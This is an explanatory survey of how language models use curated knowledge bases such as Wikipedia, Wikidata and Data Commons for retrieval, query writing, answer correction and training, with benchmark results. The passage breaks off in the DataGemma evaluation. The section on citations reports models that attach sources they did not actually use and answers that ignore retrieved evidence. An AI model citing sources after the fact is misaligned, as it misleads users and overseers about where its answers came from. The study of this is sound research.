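# Using Curated Knowledge Bases to Ground and Align Language Models

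## What a curated knowledge base is and how a language model can use one

A curated knowledge base is an organised store of statements that people or institutions select, source, correct and sometimes remove under agreed rules. Wikipedia is the most familiar example. Others hold structured records instead of prose: Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database of general facts; Data Commons, Google's collection of official statistics; and the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), in which the US National Library of Medicine links medical vocabularies. All of them exist outside any AI system, and people can search, cite and change them.

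A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, instead stores facts from its training text across its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Researchers use the term *parametric knowledge* for what a model can produce from its weights alone. They also connect models to knowledge bases, and call it *grounding* when an answer depends on identified outside statements. One aim is to reduce false answers. Another is to help with *alignment*, the effort to make an AI system act as its developers, its users and society intend.

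### Why parametric knowledge is hard to work with

Researchers have to ask a model questions to find out what its weights contain, because nobody can read this from the weights directly. But a test covers only the questions that somebody thought of. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tried to get around this limit by having three models write encyclopedias without outside sources. Each model began with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, and the links in each article supplied the next subjects. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles this way. The researchers then split a sample of the articles into single claims and had another model compare each claim with outside evidence, mostly Wikipedia.

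In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2%, and was insufficient to judge the other 30.5%. The undecided claims are hard to interpret because they could be obscure truths or plausible inventions, and the check can't tell which. The supported share fell from 94% one link away from Bush to 56% six links away, while the refuted share stayed at 2% or below. Even a million articles don't give a complete list of the facts stored in the model's weights, because each article is a single attempt and the model may state a missing fact when asked a different question.

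Dating a fact in a language model is also hard, because the training text stops at a cutoff and the weights don't record when or where the model learned each fact. *NanoKnow* (2026) describes tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text as an open research question, and adds that models recall rare facts poorly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists outdated knowledge as a limit of language models, along with confidently invented claims and thin coverage of specialist or private material.

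Several methods can change one fact in a model by altering its weights, but the facts that depend on it often stay as they were. *SUIT* (2025) tested three such methods on 100 single edits about well-known entities, and facts that follow logically from the edited one came out right in only 19% to 26% of cases. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, puts weight-editing methods below 50% on tests of this kind and finds that stating the new fact in the prompt works better. *Co-LMLM* (2026) attributes the problem to the weights entangling facts with the representation of language itself, so that no fact is stored in a separate place.

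*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) lists six properties that written knowledge has and that knowledge stored in a model's parameters lacks or has only weakly. People can inspect written knowledge, edit one item at a time, combine items, pass them to another model or person, test them against new data, and attribute them to a source.

### Triples, graphs and curation

The smallest unit in a structured knowledge base is usually the *triple*: a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Chile, capital, Santiago). Triples that share entities form a *knowledge graph*, a network whose nodes are entities and whose links are relations. A *hop* is one step along a link. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes simple statements like these from general ones such as "all capitals are cities". General statements belong to the *ontology*, the agreed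 list of the kinds of things and relations that the knowledge base may use, often with rules. From the rule about capitals and the triple above, software can derive that Santiago is a city, even though nobody entered that fact. It can also use the rule to catch a mistaken entry, such as one that gives a person as Chile's capital.

*Curation* is the work of selecting, sourcing, correcting and removing statements. It distinguishes a knowledge base from a web crawl, the bulk copy of web pages on which developers train models. For example, Keiko Fujimori became Peru's ninth president in a decade when she took office on 28 July 2026 (Briceño, 2026, *Keiko Fujimori is inaugurated as Peru's president following a narrow election victory*). A crawl contains pages that present each of the nine, with equal confidence, as the current president. A curated entry can list them with dates, and an editor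 who finds a mistake can fix it in one place.

A graph that software extracts from text can look just like a curated one. AutoSchemaKG, an automatic system that Gao and colleagues describe, turned more than 50 million documents into a graph of over 900 million nodes and 5.9 billion links. Its relations are free phrases taken from the text, whereas Wikidata's come from a vocabulary that people maintain. Loose phrasing causes problems, as *Generating Knowledge Graphs by Employing Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) reports of its own output. Some triples were too vague to use, such as "ontology alignment selects mapping", and near-duplicates such as "heterogeneous ontology" and "distributed and heterogeneous ontology" had no link between them.

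Language models now do much of this extraction. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*, list the checks that developers add: a fixed set of permitted relations, removal of duplicates, and merging of different names for the same thing. Extraction was slow at first. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite 281 minutes to process a million tokens (word fragments) with GPT-4 in GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that builds a graph from documents before answering questions about them. They also cite newer methods that cut update time by 95%, so the slowness is probably temporary. The lasting difference from a curated knowledge base is that no person or institution has accepted the individual statements in an extracted graph.

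Curation takes labour and leaves gaps. Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, required large investments and remained incomplete, and Wikidata depends on volunteers continuing to contribute.

### One question, four uses

If a language model has only its weights to rely on and its training text ends before July 2026, it will answer the question "Who is the president of Peru?" with the name of one of Fujimori's predecessors. A knowledge base can help at four points.

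The commonest is retrieval before answering. Software cuts the source into passages and computes an *embedding* for each, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It computes an embedding for the question too, fetches the nearest passages, and gives them to the model along with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave this method its name, usually shortened to RAG. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and scored each chunk z against a question x by multiplying the two embeddings together, number by number, and adding up the products. In one version of their system, the probability of an answer y is then a weighted sum over the five or ten best chunks:

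p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

A chunk influences the answer in proportion to the relevance score the retriever gives it. The system answered 44.5% of a standard set of search-engine questions exactly right, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval. Most later systems skip this weighted sum and paste the retrieved text or triples into the prompt.

Lewis and colleagues, who use Peru's presidency as an example, also tested the system on 82 offices of state that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked who held each office, giving the system a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the matching copy, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong copy, the figures fell to 12% and 4%. The researchers swapped the copies between runs without retraining the system.

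The second use is to run a formal query instead of searching for similar text. The model translates the question into a language such as SPARQL, the standard for knowledge graphs, and asks for every entity that fills the gap in (Peru, head of state, ?) with no end date. The same query on the same data always returns the same record. The translation is difficult because the model has to match "Peru" to the right entry, a step called *entity linking*, and then pick the right relation. Either "head of state" or "head of government" works for Peru, but if the question is about the president of Germany, "head of government" returns the chancellor. Wang and colleagues describe one remedy, in which the model writes only the structure of the query and a lookup in the graph supplies the identifiers. An empty result could mean either that nobody holds the office or that nobody has entered the holder.

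The knowledge base can also be used to correct an answer after the model has drafted it. *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations* (Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which a program extracts the claims from the model's draft, finds the relevant facts in a graph, compares the two, and rewrites whatever conflicts. If the draft named Martín Vizcarra, who became president in 2018, the comparison would show that the graph lists Fujimori instead. A language model performs every step, so each can introduce a new error, and Lavrinovics and colleagues doubt that such chains will scale. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose, in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, still see an advantage over retrieval, because the answer may go beyond what the graph contains. The checker then needs a third verdict besides "supported" and "unsupported",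 because a claim that an incomplete graph cannot settle may well be true.

The last use is training. Developers can add triples to the training text, or hide the name in "the president of Peru is ..." and adjust the weights until the model fills it in. They can also draw questions from a graph and reward correct answers. All of these methods put the facts back into the weights, so a model trained on a June 2026 copy of the knowledge base would still name Fujimori's predecessor in August. Lavrinovics and colleagues make the same objection to the whole approach. Training works better for knowledge that changes slowly, or for teaching the model to link facts together, than for facts that change often, such as who is president.

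### Factuality, source support and consensus

Research on grounded models measures at least three properties, and "accurate" can refer to any of them. *Factuality* is whether a statement is true. *Source support* is whether the cited source contains what the answer attributes to it. The third is whether a statement agrees with the consensus recorded in the knowledge base, meaning what its curators accept at the time.

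The experiment by Lewis and colleagues with an old copy of Wikipedia shows how the three differ. Suppose somebody asks who was president of Peru in December 2018, and the knowledge base is the copy from December 2016. Pedro Pablo Kuczynski was president in 2016, but Vizcarra replaced him in March 2018.

| Answer and citation | True? | Supported by the cited source? | Agrees with the knowledge base? |
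|---|---|---|---|
| Kuczynski, citing the 2016 article on the presidency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vizcarra, citing the same 2016 article | Yes | No | No |
| Vizcarra, citing a newspaper report of March 2018 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kuczynski, citing an article on Peru's rivers | No | No | Yes |

An evaluation that used this knowledge base as its answer key would mark both Kuczynski answers correct. Consensus can differ from the truth because of delay, but also because curators make the same mistake or settle a contested matter in favour of one side. Lewis and colleagues warned that Wikipedia will probably never be entirely factual or free of bias.

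Sources often fail to support the answers that models base on them, so this support needs to be measured separately. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) treats source support as distinct from factual correctness, and *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an audit in which sources did not fully support up to 90% of models' medical answers.

A citation can also pass a support check even if the model didn't use the cited passage to produce its answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains that a model can write the answer from its weights and then attach whichever passage fits. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often this happens by replacing a date in the retrieved passages with a false one and asking again. A model that repeats the original date cannot have taken it from the passages. The share of such answers ranged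 from 1.2% in the smallest model, which has half a billion weights, to 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. It rose with size in the one model family they tested at several sizes. Automatic support checks detected these answers no better than chance.

The models were small, and the result depends on how wrong the date is. For the largest model, the share was 8.5% when the date was moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it was moved by more than a century, though ignoring a date that is a century out is arguably good behaviour. About a quarter of that model's answers were more useful, because they gave both the passage's date and the date from the model's weights and noted that the source looked wrong. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) repeats a much higher earlier estimate, up to 57% of citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization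 in RAG Citations* found that the best-known earlier test, by Wallat and colleagues, lacked a control, which is a reason not to rely on the higher number.

### Five claims about alignment

A curated knowledge base might serve alignment in five ways. Each is a claim that evidence could count against.

1. Grounded models give truer answers. When Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of machine-written quiz clues, the raters judged the grounded clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the ungrounded one in 7.1%. Current models start with far more in their weights, so a fair test now compares the same recent model with and without the knowledge base, and takes its answer key from somewhere else. Truth is also only part of alignment, since an assistant can mislead with a careful choice of true facts.

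2. People can check the reasons for an answer. Lavrinovics and colleagues point out that a user could trace an answer back to the triples behind it, provided the model uses them properly. The findings of Abbas and colleagues put pressure on that proviso. The presence of citations proves little here; the evidence to look for is that readers catch more errors and that the cited record actually shaped the answer.

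3. Developers can supervise a model without human ratings. They commonly train models on people's judgements of answers, and people can reward an answer for sounding right. A comparison with stored triples yields a score with no rater involved, and Wang and colleagues describe a project that generated millions of true-or-false questions from a graph. Human judgement still enters, through the curators. The open question is whether a model trained on such scores improves on anything the graph leaves out.

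4. People can correct a model's knowledge from outside. The swapped copies of Wikipedia are good evidence for this, and the poor record of weight editing makes the alternative look worse. The claim fails wherever a model keeps to its weights after somebody has corrected the record.

5. A knowledge base can hold an explicit record of norms: laws, a company's policies, past rulings on hard cases. A model could look up the rule that applies, and the people it affects could read the rule, dispute it and have it changed. Factuality gives little help here, because a rule is not true or false in the way a statement about Peru's president is. Its standing comes from whoever adopted it, so a test has to ask both whether the model's behaviour follows the written rule and who had a say in writing it.

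## Wikidata: answering questions by querying a public knowledge graph

Wikidata is a good place to test whether formal queries make a model's answers more accurate and easier to check, because anyone can read, edit and query it for free. It has about 119 million entries, which around 24,000 volunteers maintain and extend each month, according to *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), a statement by Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata's software.

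### What an entry contains

Wikidata calls an entry an *item* and gives it an identifier that starts with Q. Relations are *properties*, with identifiers that start with P. A statement joins an item to a value through a property, as any triple does, but Wikidata lets editors attach more to it. The statement that John Kasich was governor of Ohio has these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | John Kasich |
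| Property | position held (P39) |
| Value | governor of Ohio (Q17989863) |
| Qualifiers | start time (P580): January 2011; end time (P582): January 2019 |
| References | publications or web pages that support the statement |
| Rank | preferred, normal or deprecated |

References and ranks let editors record a disagreement without settling it first. If two biographies give different birth years for a painter, editors can enter both years, cite the source of each, and mark one as preferred if the evidence favours it. They can also keep a year that later research disproved and mark it as deprecated, so that other editors know not to add it again.

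Software often reads only part of this. Queries on Wikidata can use several prefixes, which *OmniRetrieval* (2026) lists for the models it tests. The short form, `wdt:`, returns only the values of a property's best-ranked statements, without qualifiers or references. If editors have marked one of the painter's birth years as preferred, a model that uses the short form gets that year and no sign of a dispute. To get the rest, it has to use the longer forms: `p:` for the full statement, `ps:` for its value and `pq:` for its qualifiers.

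More than a quarter of the statements in Wikidata have no reference for a reader to follow up. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.7 billion statements in a copy from November 2025, of which about 72% had at least one reference and 36% had at least one qualifier. The count doesn't show whether the references support the statements.

### One question, from words to rows

*GRISP* (Walter and Bast, 2026) works through the question "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?" Answering it takes two hops, from the film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The system does this in four steps.

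1. A small language model drafts the query with ordinary names in place of identifiers: find whoever has the relation "director" to "Pulp Fiction", then find that person's "place of birth".
2. The system searches Wikidata for "Pulp Fiction". The results include the 1994 film (Q104123) and an item for pulp fiction as a common noun (Q351718). The model ranks the candidates and picks the film. This is the entity-linking step.
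3. The system asks the graph which properties the film's entry has, and gets back director (P57), producer (P162) and screenwriter (P58), among others. The model picks P57. The same procedure on the director's entry yields place of birth (P19).
4. The system runs the finished query:

```
SELECT ?place WHERE {
  wd:Q104123 wdt:P57 ?d .
  ?d wdt:P19 ?place .
}
```

The query returns one row, Q185582, which is Knoxville. The unnamed director, `?d`, is Quentin Tarantino (Q3772). A model or a template can then word the answer as "Quentin Tarantino, who directed *Pulp Fiction*, was born in Knoxville."

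Each step can fail, often without any sign. If the model had picked the common noun in step 2, the system would have detected the error, because that item has no director. But when two films share a title, both have directors, so picking the wrong film would lead to a birthplace with no error message. Choosing "producer" instead of "director" in step 3 would also return a real birthplace, but for a different person.

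Queries are harder to structure correctly when the question involves time. *GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) gives the example "Who was the Governor of Ohio by the end of 2011?" The model has to know that Wikidata has a single item for "governor of Ohio" and that the dates are qualifiers. Its query then has to select terms that began on or before 31 December 2011 and either ended later or have no end date. A query that requires an end date leaves out anyone still in office. A model without access to the graph will almost certainly invent the identifier for the office.

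GRISP accepts the first query that runs and returns something, which is a weak test of correctness. On QALD-10, a set of real-world questions with expert-written queries, 46% of the queries it returned scored zero. The result for "All British monarchs" might omit Elizabeth II, and the procedure would not detect the omission.

A model can also introduce errors when it puts query results into words. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash checked 79 answers that a model wrote after looking up facts in Wikidata. The retrieved material supported 54 of them.

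### Why the query is useful to a reader

A reader who doubts the Knoxville answer can paste the query into Wikidata's public query page, look up the three identifiers in it, and run it again. This explains the answer better than most citations do, because a model can add a citation after the fact, but if software shows the returned rows directly, the answer must have come from the graph. That is less certain once a model rewrites the rows as prose, as the 25 unsupported answers in the study by Alsayyed and colleagues show.

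Rerunning a query on the live graph may give a different answer from the original because the data may have changed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, reran the 50 reference queries of a 2017 test and found that four no longer returned anything. They suspected that Wikidata had changed in the meantime. Reproducing an answer exactly therefore requires the date of the original query and a copy of the graph saved at that time.

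Most people can't read SPARQL, so the query also needs a translation. Xu and colleagues' system provides one by stating in its answer how it interpreted the question. When a user asked where "Bronx" took place, meaning the film *A Bronx Tale*, the system replied that the film's *filming location* includes New Jersey and New York. The user wanted to know where the story is set, which Wikidata records under a separate property, "narrative location". Because the answer specifies "filming location", the user can spot the mistake without seeing any code.

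### From a trained parser to agents that explore

That system, WikiSP, came out of Stanford in 2023 and translates a question into a query in a single pass. A separate program first links the names in the question to items, then a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights writes the SPARQL. The researchers trained the model on 2,431 questions paired with queries. Xu and colleagues changed the query language so that the model could write `place_of_birth` instead of P19, because they thought it impossible for a model to memorise the identifiers. People also make mistakes with identifiers. Slides by Xu and colleagues give Q3221690 for "automobile model", where their paper has Q3231690. When the linking program missed a name, the model could copy it from the question, and a search would find the item later.

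WikiSP answered 65.5% of its test questions exactly right. The questions came from Google's search suggestions, so they concerned popular subjects, and GPT-3 did well on them on its own. On the development set, GPT-3 answered 66.4% of the questions correctly, 26.5% incompletely and 7.1% wrongly. Xu and colleagues proposed to show WikiSP's answer where possible and otherwise a reply that begins "GPT-3 guesses that". They report that this cuts wrong answers to 3.7%. However, the calculation uses GPT-3's guess for every question that WikiSP got wrong, so it assumes that users notice and reject all of WikiSP's wrong answers, which the researchers didn't test.

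Later systems let the model explore Wikidata before settling on a query. *SPINACH* (Liu, Semnani and colleagues, 2024) modelled its agent on how an expert works. At each step, the agent writes down a thought and picks one of five actions: search for an item or property, open an entry, see examples of how editors use a property, run a query, or stop. One user asked which instruments people at the University of Washington School of Music play, and how many people play each. The agent's first full query failed because it contained an invented identifier. The agent then tried simpler queries, opened an entry, found the error, and had a working query after 13 actions.

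Liu and colleagues also built a harder test from a forum where Wikidata users ask each other for help with queries. A typical request was for the academic ancestors and descendants of the mathematician Leonhard Euler. These questions have long answers, so the researchers scored them by F1, which gives partial credit. If a query returns *r* rows, the reference answer has *g* rows, and *c* rows match, then

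F1 = 2c / (r + g)

A query that returns two of the three correct rows and one wrong row scores 4/6, or 0.67. On the forum questions, GPT-4o averaged 4.0 out of 100 when answering from its weights, while the SPINACH agent averaged 45.3.

Walter and Bast's GRASP follows the same idea but works on any knowledge graph that accepts SPARQL, with no training or examples. When Walter and Bast removed the search tools, so that the open model Qwen2.5 72B could only run queries, its score on QALD-7, an older set of questions in the same series, fell from 73.5 to 52.6. *KGVoyager* (2026) still uses this approach, instructing the model to search, explore, and then build and test its query in stages.

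The table gives F1 scores for four systems, as reported by Xu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Walter and Bast. Scoring rules and samples differ slightly, so small gaps between the scores mean little.

| System | Model | QALD-7 | QALD-10 | WikiSP's test | Forum questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSP (2023) | LLaMA 7B | 43.6 | – | 71.9 | 7.1 |
| SPINACH (2024) | GPT-4o | 74.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 45.3 |
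| GRASP with feedback (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 81.5 | 70.6 | 75.2 | 42.6 |
| GRISP (2026) | Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3 | 39.6 | 80.3 | 33.9 |

GRASP did even better on QALD-10 with OpenAI's o4-mini, scoring 82.3 on 100 questions. GRISP, which uses a small trained model, remains competitive when it has been trained on thousands of similar questions, and it needs only seconds on a single consumer graphics card. It does badly on QALD-7, which has 100 training examples, but more data helps. *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (2026) describes how an agent turned logged queries from Wikidata users into questions, and a version of GRISP trained on the resulting question-query pairs scored 63.4 on QALD-7.

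The newest results come from *Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026), which used deliberately difficult questions. The researchers started with questions such as which race took place at the Circuit de Monaco as part of the 1986 Formula One championship. They replaced the circuit's name with a description, "a street circuit for auto racing", and did the same to other names. After each replacement, a program confirmed that the question still had exactly one answer in the graph and that removing any of the new conditions would allow another answer. The final test had 50 of these questions and 50 simple ones about a named item.

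Models used the same 13 functions for reading the graph in two different setups. In one, every result went straight into the conversation. In the other, the model wrote Python code, kept results in variables and printed only selected results. Using code raised Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that runs on one graphics processor, from 60 to 74 correct answers out of 100, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna from 49 to 61. On the hard questions alone, their scores rose from 20 to 28 and from 9 to 19 out of 50. Both models reached the right entry more often with code, but once they reached it, they answered correctly about as often either way, so the gain came from searching further. The comparison didn't hold the amount of searching equal, and it used small or inexpensive models at low reasoning effort, so the strongest current models may well do better.

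The code-writing systems are accurate, but their answers are harder to check than those of SPINACH and GRASP, which each end with a single query. The code-writing systems end with an answer and a log, which for a hard question held an average of 620 calls to the graph for Qwen and 15,575 for gpt-6-luna. A reader could rerun the code, but would struggle to follow the reasoning through it. Asking the model to finish by writing a short query that confirms its answer might provide a readable explanation, though Chenene and colleagues didn't try this.

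### Model errors and missing entries

Most of the remaining errors in these tests come from the systems that search and write queries. Xu and colleagues found that, of WikiSP's 111 failures on the development set, 35.1% came from wrong or missing items in the linking step and 17.1% from wrong properties. WikiSP wrote a reasonable query that returned nothing in only seven cases (6.3%), such as when it looked up Patrick Henry's residence, which was missing from his entry. Liu and colleagues looked at 20 bad failures on the forum questions and traced 40% to problems with properties, 30% to queries too complicated for the model, and the rest to insufficient exploration, unwanted conditions or formatting. When Walter and Bast gave GRISP the correct query structure and left it to fill in the identifiers, its score on QALD-10 rose from 39.6 to 86.9.

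But researchers remove most of the questions that Wikidata can't answer when they build such tests. Xu and colleagues converted an older set of questions and dropped 9% of them, including all those about countries' trade partners, which Wikidata didn't record. Liu and colleagues kept only forum discussions whose last query returned a result. Chenene and colleagues made sure the graph contained an answer to every hard question, so missing entries can't explain failures on those questions, although bad wording might. All of these tests also take their answer key from Wikidata. A system that repeats a wrong entry gets full marks, so the tests can't measure how much error wrong entries cause.

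Questions from other sources give a rough idea of Wikidata's gaps. In *MultiHal*, Lavrinovics, Hose and colleagues (2025) took about 31,000 questions from seven existing tests of false answers by language models. They searched Wikidata for paths of at most two hops from something in the question to something in the known answer, and had GPT-4o Mini judge whether each path was relevant. Only 7,095 questions, about 23%, had a path judged relevant. Wikidata may still contain answers to some of the others, because the linking program may have missed items and some answers lie more than two hops away. Some questions also ask for explanations or definitions that no triple can express. Even so, 23% is far below the near-complete coverage that the query-writing tests assume.

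When Lavrinovics and colleagues gave models the good paths along with the questions, the average similarity between the models' answers and the reference answers rose by 0.12 to 0.36. This shows that models can use the right path when they get it, but not that they would find it themselves, because the researchers had used the reference answers to select the paths.

Alsayyed and colleagues tested the whole process, using an answer key compiled mostly from Wikipedia. On 80 multi-hop questions, their main automatic evaluator rated 77.5% of a model's answers as factual when the model had access to Wikidata, and 38.75% when it did not. Ratings from two other evaluators also rose substantially. This is encouraging, but the model was an open model from 2024, and it could also fetch Wikipedia articles when Wikidata was not enough. Some of the improvement may come from reading the same pages that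 were used to compile the answer key.

### The Wikidata Embedding Project

In October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland gave developers another way to search Wikidata by opening a free database of embeddings made from its entries, built with the search company Jina AI and the database company DataStax. Software writes out an entry's statements as text, and a Jina model turns the text into an embedding. The database then finds entries for a question the way RAG finds passages. The service combines this with keyword search and re-sorts the results by relevance. It started with English, French and Arabic.

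*The Wikidata open source knowledge graph semantic search and AI*, a set of slides, illustrates the method with the question "Who is Maya Angelou's spouse?" The search returns the entries for Angelou and Paul du Feu without anyone having to know an identifier or write a query, and a language model receives both entries along with the question.

The embeddings cover a minority of Wikidata. A request on Wikimedia Phabricator, *Add Wikidata Vector Database to WMF infrastructure for easy access*, counts about 23 million entries, all those with at least one Wikipedia article. That is roughly a fifth of the total. The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025) reported 30 million at launch. By either count, most of the obscure entries are missing, and models' own knowledge is weakest on obscure subjects. The embeddings also lag behind the graph. The version released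 in July 2026 reflects Wikidata as of May, before Keiko Fujimori became president of Peru. A search would still find Peru's entry, but a model would have to read the live entry to get her name.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes that second step easy. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and databases, so a developer can connect a model to Wikidata without writing custom software. A package description on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, lists tools that search for properties by name, fetch an item's statements, and run any SPARQL query. One tool gets all the values for an item and property, including deprecated ones, with their references and ranks. The other tools omit references and deprecated values, so a fact-checking system that relies on them can't tell a claim editors have rejected from one nobody has entered.

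Similarity search alone lacks much of what makes a knowledge graph useful. It returns a limited number of close matches, but "Which actors graduated from Harvard?" needs a complete list and "What is the tallest mountain?" needs a comparison of heights. It handles questions that chain several facts together poorly, because the entry that holds the answer may have little in common with the wording of the question. It also returns its closest matches even when the graph has no answer, and a reader can't inspect a similarity score the way they can inspect a query. According to heise online's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*, the operators recommend using the embeddings to find the right entries and the graph to get the facts. In the *Pulp Fiction* example, similarity search helps with step 2, while steps 3 and 4 still need the query.

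### Uneven coverage and a strained query service

Wikidata covers some groups and regions less fully than others. In the part of the graph that Shen and colleagues examined, 77% of the people with a recorded gender were men. Europe and North America accounted for 52% of the subjects with coordinates and South Asia for 8%, though about a quarter of the world's people live there. History explains some of the gender imbalance, and volunteers' interests probably explain much of the regional one. A system that treats an empty result as "no" is likely to be wrong more often about the places that volunteers have neglected.

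Shen and colleagues also tried to make statements easier to check by linking them to sentences, tables and fact boxes that mention the same fact in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. After merging duplicates, they found such a mention for 68% of facts. Five languages accounted for 63% of the mentions, so readers of smaller languages will often have to check a fact in another language. The project also flags statements that seem to conflict, such as two values where a property should have one. It treats these as possible errors for a person to examine, since both values may be legitimate.

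The size of the graph limits which queries people can run on it. In 2024 Liu and colleagues put it at 15 billion triples, growing by about a billion a year. This is much higher than FactNet's 1.7 billion statements because one statement with its qualifiers and references takes several triples to store. The public query service stops any query after 60 seconds, and experienced users add clauses to their queries so that they finish in time. To reduce the load on the service, the Wikimedia Foundation split the graph in 2025 and moved scholarly articles to a separate query service. A question that links a researcher's life to their papers may now need both services, which adds a step where a model can make a mistake.

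Agents could add to the load on Wikidata's public query service. Chenene and colleagues ran their experiments on a saved copy of Wikidata, so the 15,575 calls made for a single question did not affect other users. If a popular assistant searched the public service in the same way, it would compete for capacity with the volunteers who use queries to find and fix mistakes.

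## Data Commons: replacing a model's numbers with official statistics

Wikidata is a poor source for a question such as how unemployment in a US county has changed over twenty years. As Guha, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) note in *Data Commons*, it tends not to keep detailed figures over time. Google built the knowledge base of the same name to gather such figures in one place. According to the project, it now holds more than 250 billion data points from publishers such as the United Nations, the World Bank, national census offices and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Google Search also uses it, for example to show a graph when someone searches for life expectancy in Vietnam.

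### One ontology for many publishers

Statistical agencies use different formats and different names for the same thing. Suppose one census office has a column called "Hispanic women" and another has "females of Hispanic origin". Before either table enters Data Commons, somebody has to write a file that maps its columns to a shared ontology, which extends Schema.org, a vocabulary that millions of websites use to label their content. Both columns become the same *statistical variable*, a count of people whose gender is female and whose race is Hispanic. Places also get shared identifiers, so software doesn't confuse the country of Georgia (`country/GEO`) with the US state.

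An *observation* is the value of one variable for one place at one date. Data Commons' *Glossary of common terms* gives the example of median income in Brookmont, Maryland, which was $126,199 in 2018. Some observations need extra information to be read correctly. About 36% of Canadians used the internet in 1999, and Data Commons stores this as 36 with a scaling factor of 100. Without the factor, software could read it as 3,600%. Data Commons' *Key concepts and common tasks* describes how each figure is also stored with the organisation that published it, the dataset, and the part of the dataset it came from.

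This record matters because publishers disagree. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a set of test questions about Nigeria and other African countries, notes that the World Bank's indicators and national health surveys give different fertility rates. When several sources cover the same variable, Data Commons stores their figures separately and by default returns the one it ranks highest for completeness and quality. If a model reports only that figure, the user won't learn that another source disagrees, much as with the short form of a Wikidata query.

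Data Commons' coverage is very uneven. In 2023, Guha and colleagues counted 146,000 variables for the United States as a whole and an average of about 8,900 for African countries with at least five million people. There were 121,000 variables for US states and an average of 15 for their African equivalents. *The KnowWhereGraph Ontology* (2024), which describes another large knowledge graph, criticises the Data Commons ontology as "quite shallow" and objects that outsiders can access Data Commons only through services that limit the number of requests.

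### How DataGemma consulted the data

In September 2024 Google released DataGemma, a set of its open Gemma models trained to query Data Commons in plain English. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain that teaching a model the identifiers for all of Data Commons' millions of variables and relations would be too expensive. Separate software therefore translated each query. It found the variable by comparing embeddings, matched the place name as text, and used hand-written patterns to detect requests for a ranking or a comparison. It then fitted the parts into a template such as "How many XX in YY".

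DataGemma came in two versions. One used *retrieval-interleaved generation* (RIG), in which the model writes its answer as usual but adds a query beside each number. To train it, the researchers collected about 400 answers that contained statistics, had Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro model insert the queries, and corrected the results by hand. For example, they added "around the world" to a query about how many people lived on less than $1.90 a day in 2015, because it didn't name a place.

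The paper uses the question "Has the use of renewables increased in the world?" as an example. With RIG, the model and its surrounding software handle this question as follows.

1. The model drafts an answer that includes the renewable share of world energy consumption. Beside its own number it writes a query, along the lines of "What percentage of global energy consumption came from renewables in 2000?"
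2. The software identifies the variable, place and date in the query and fetches the stored figure.
3. The user sees the stored figure with a footnote naming its source.

The finished answer began with "Yes" and put renewables at 18.71% of global energy consumption, up from 16.87% in 2000. Both figures came from a database that tracks the UN's development goals. The answer described the first figure as current, but the footnote dated it to 2021. The next sentence ranked wind as the largest renewable source, followed by solar, and left out hydropower, which generated more electricity than either. RIG looks up only numbers, so it couldn't catch this error.

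RIG also does not give the model the lookup's results. In *Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons*, Chen and Ramaswami (2024) acknowledge that any later reasoning therefore ignores the retrieved figures. If the stored figures had shown a fall in renewables, the answer would still have begun with "Yes".

The other version used retrieval-augmented generation, so it fetched the data first.

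1. A trained Gemma model breaks the question into narrower ones in a few fixed forms, such as "How has renewable energy consumption changed over time in the world?"
2. Data Commons returns a table for each question it can answer.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the tables together with the user's question and writes the answer.

Here the model receives the figures before it generates an answer about whether renewables have increased. The drawback is that the input can be very long, because a broad comparison can bring in tables for every country over many years. Inputs for the researchers' sample questions averaged 38,000 tokens and reached 348,000.

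### Accuracy, missing data and false inferences

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested both versions on 101 questions they wrote themselves, 96 of them about statistics. The other five, such as a request for a haiku about data, were included to check that the training hadn't damaged the models' other abilities. The people who checked the figures were familiar with Data Commons, and some of the paper's authors worked on the evaluation. The table gives the RIG results for only the cases where Data Commons returned a figure.

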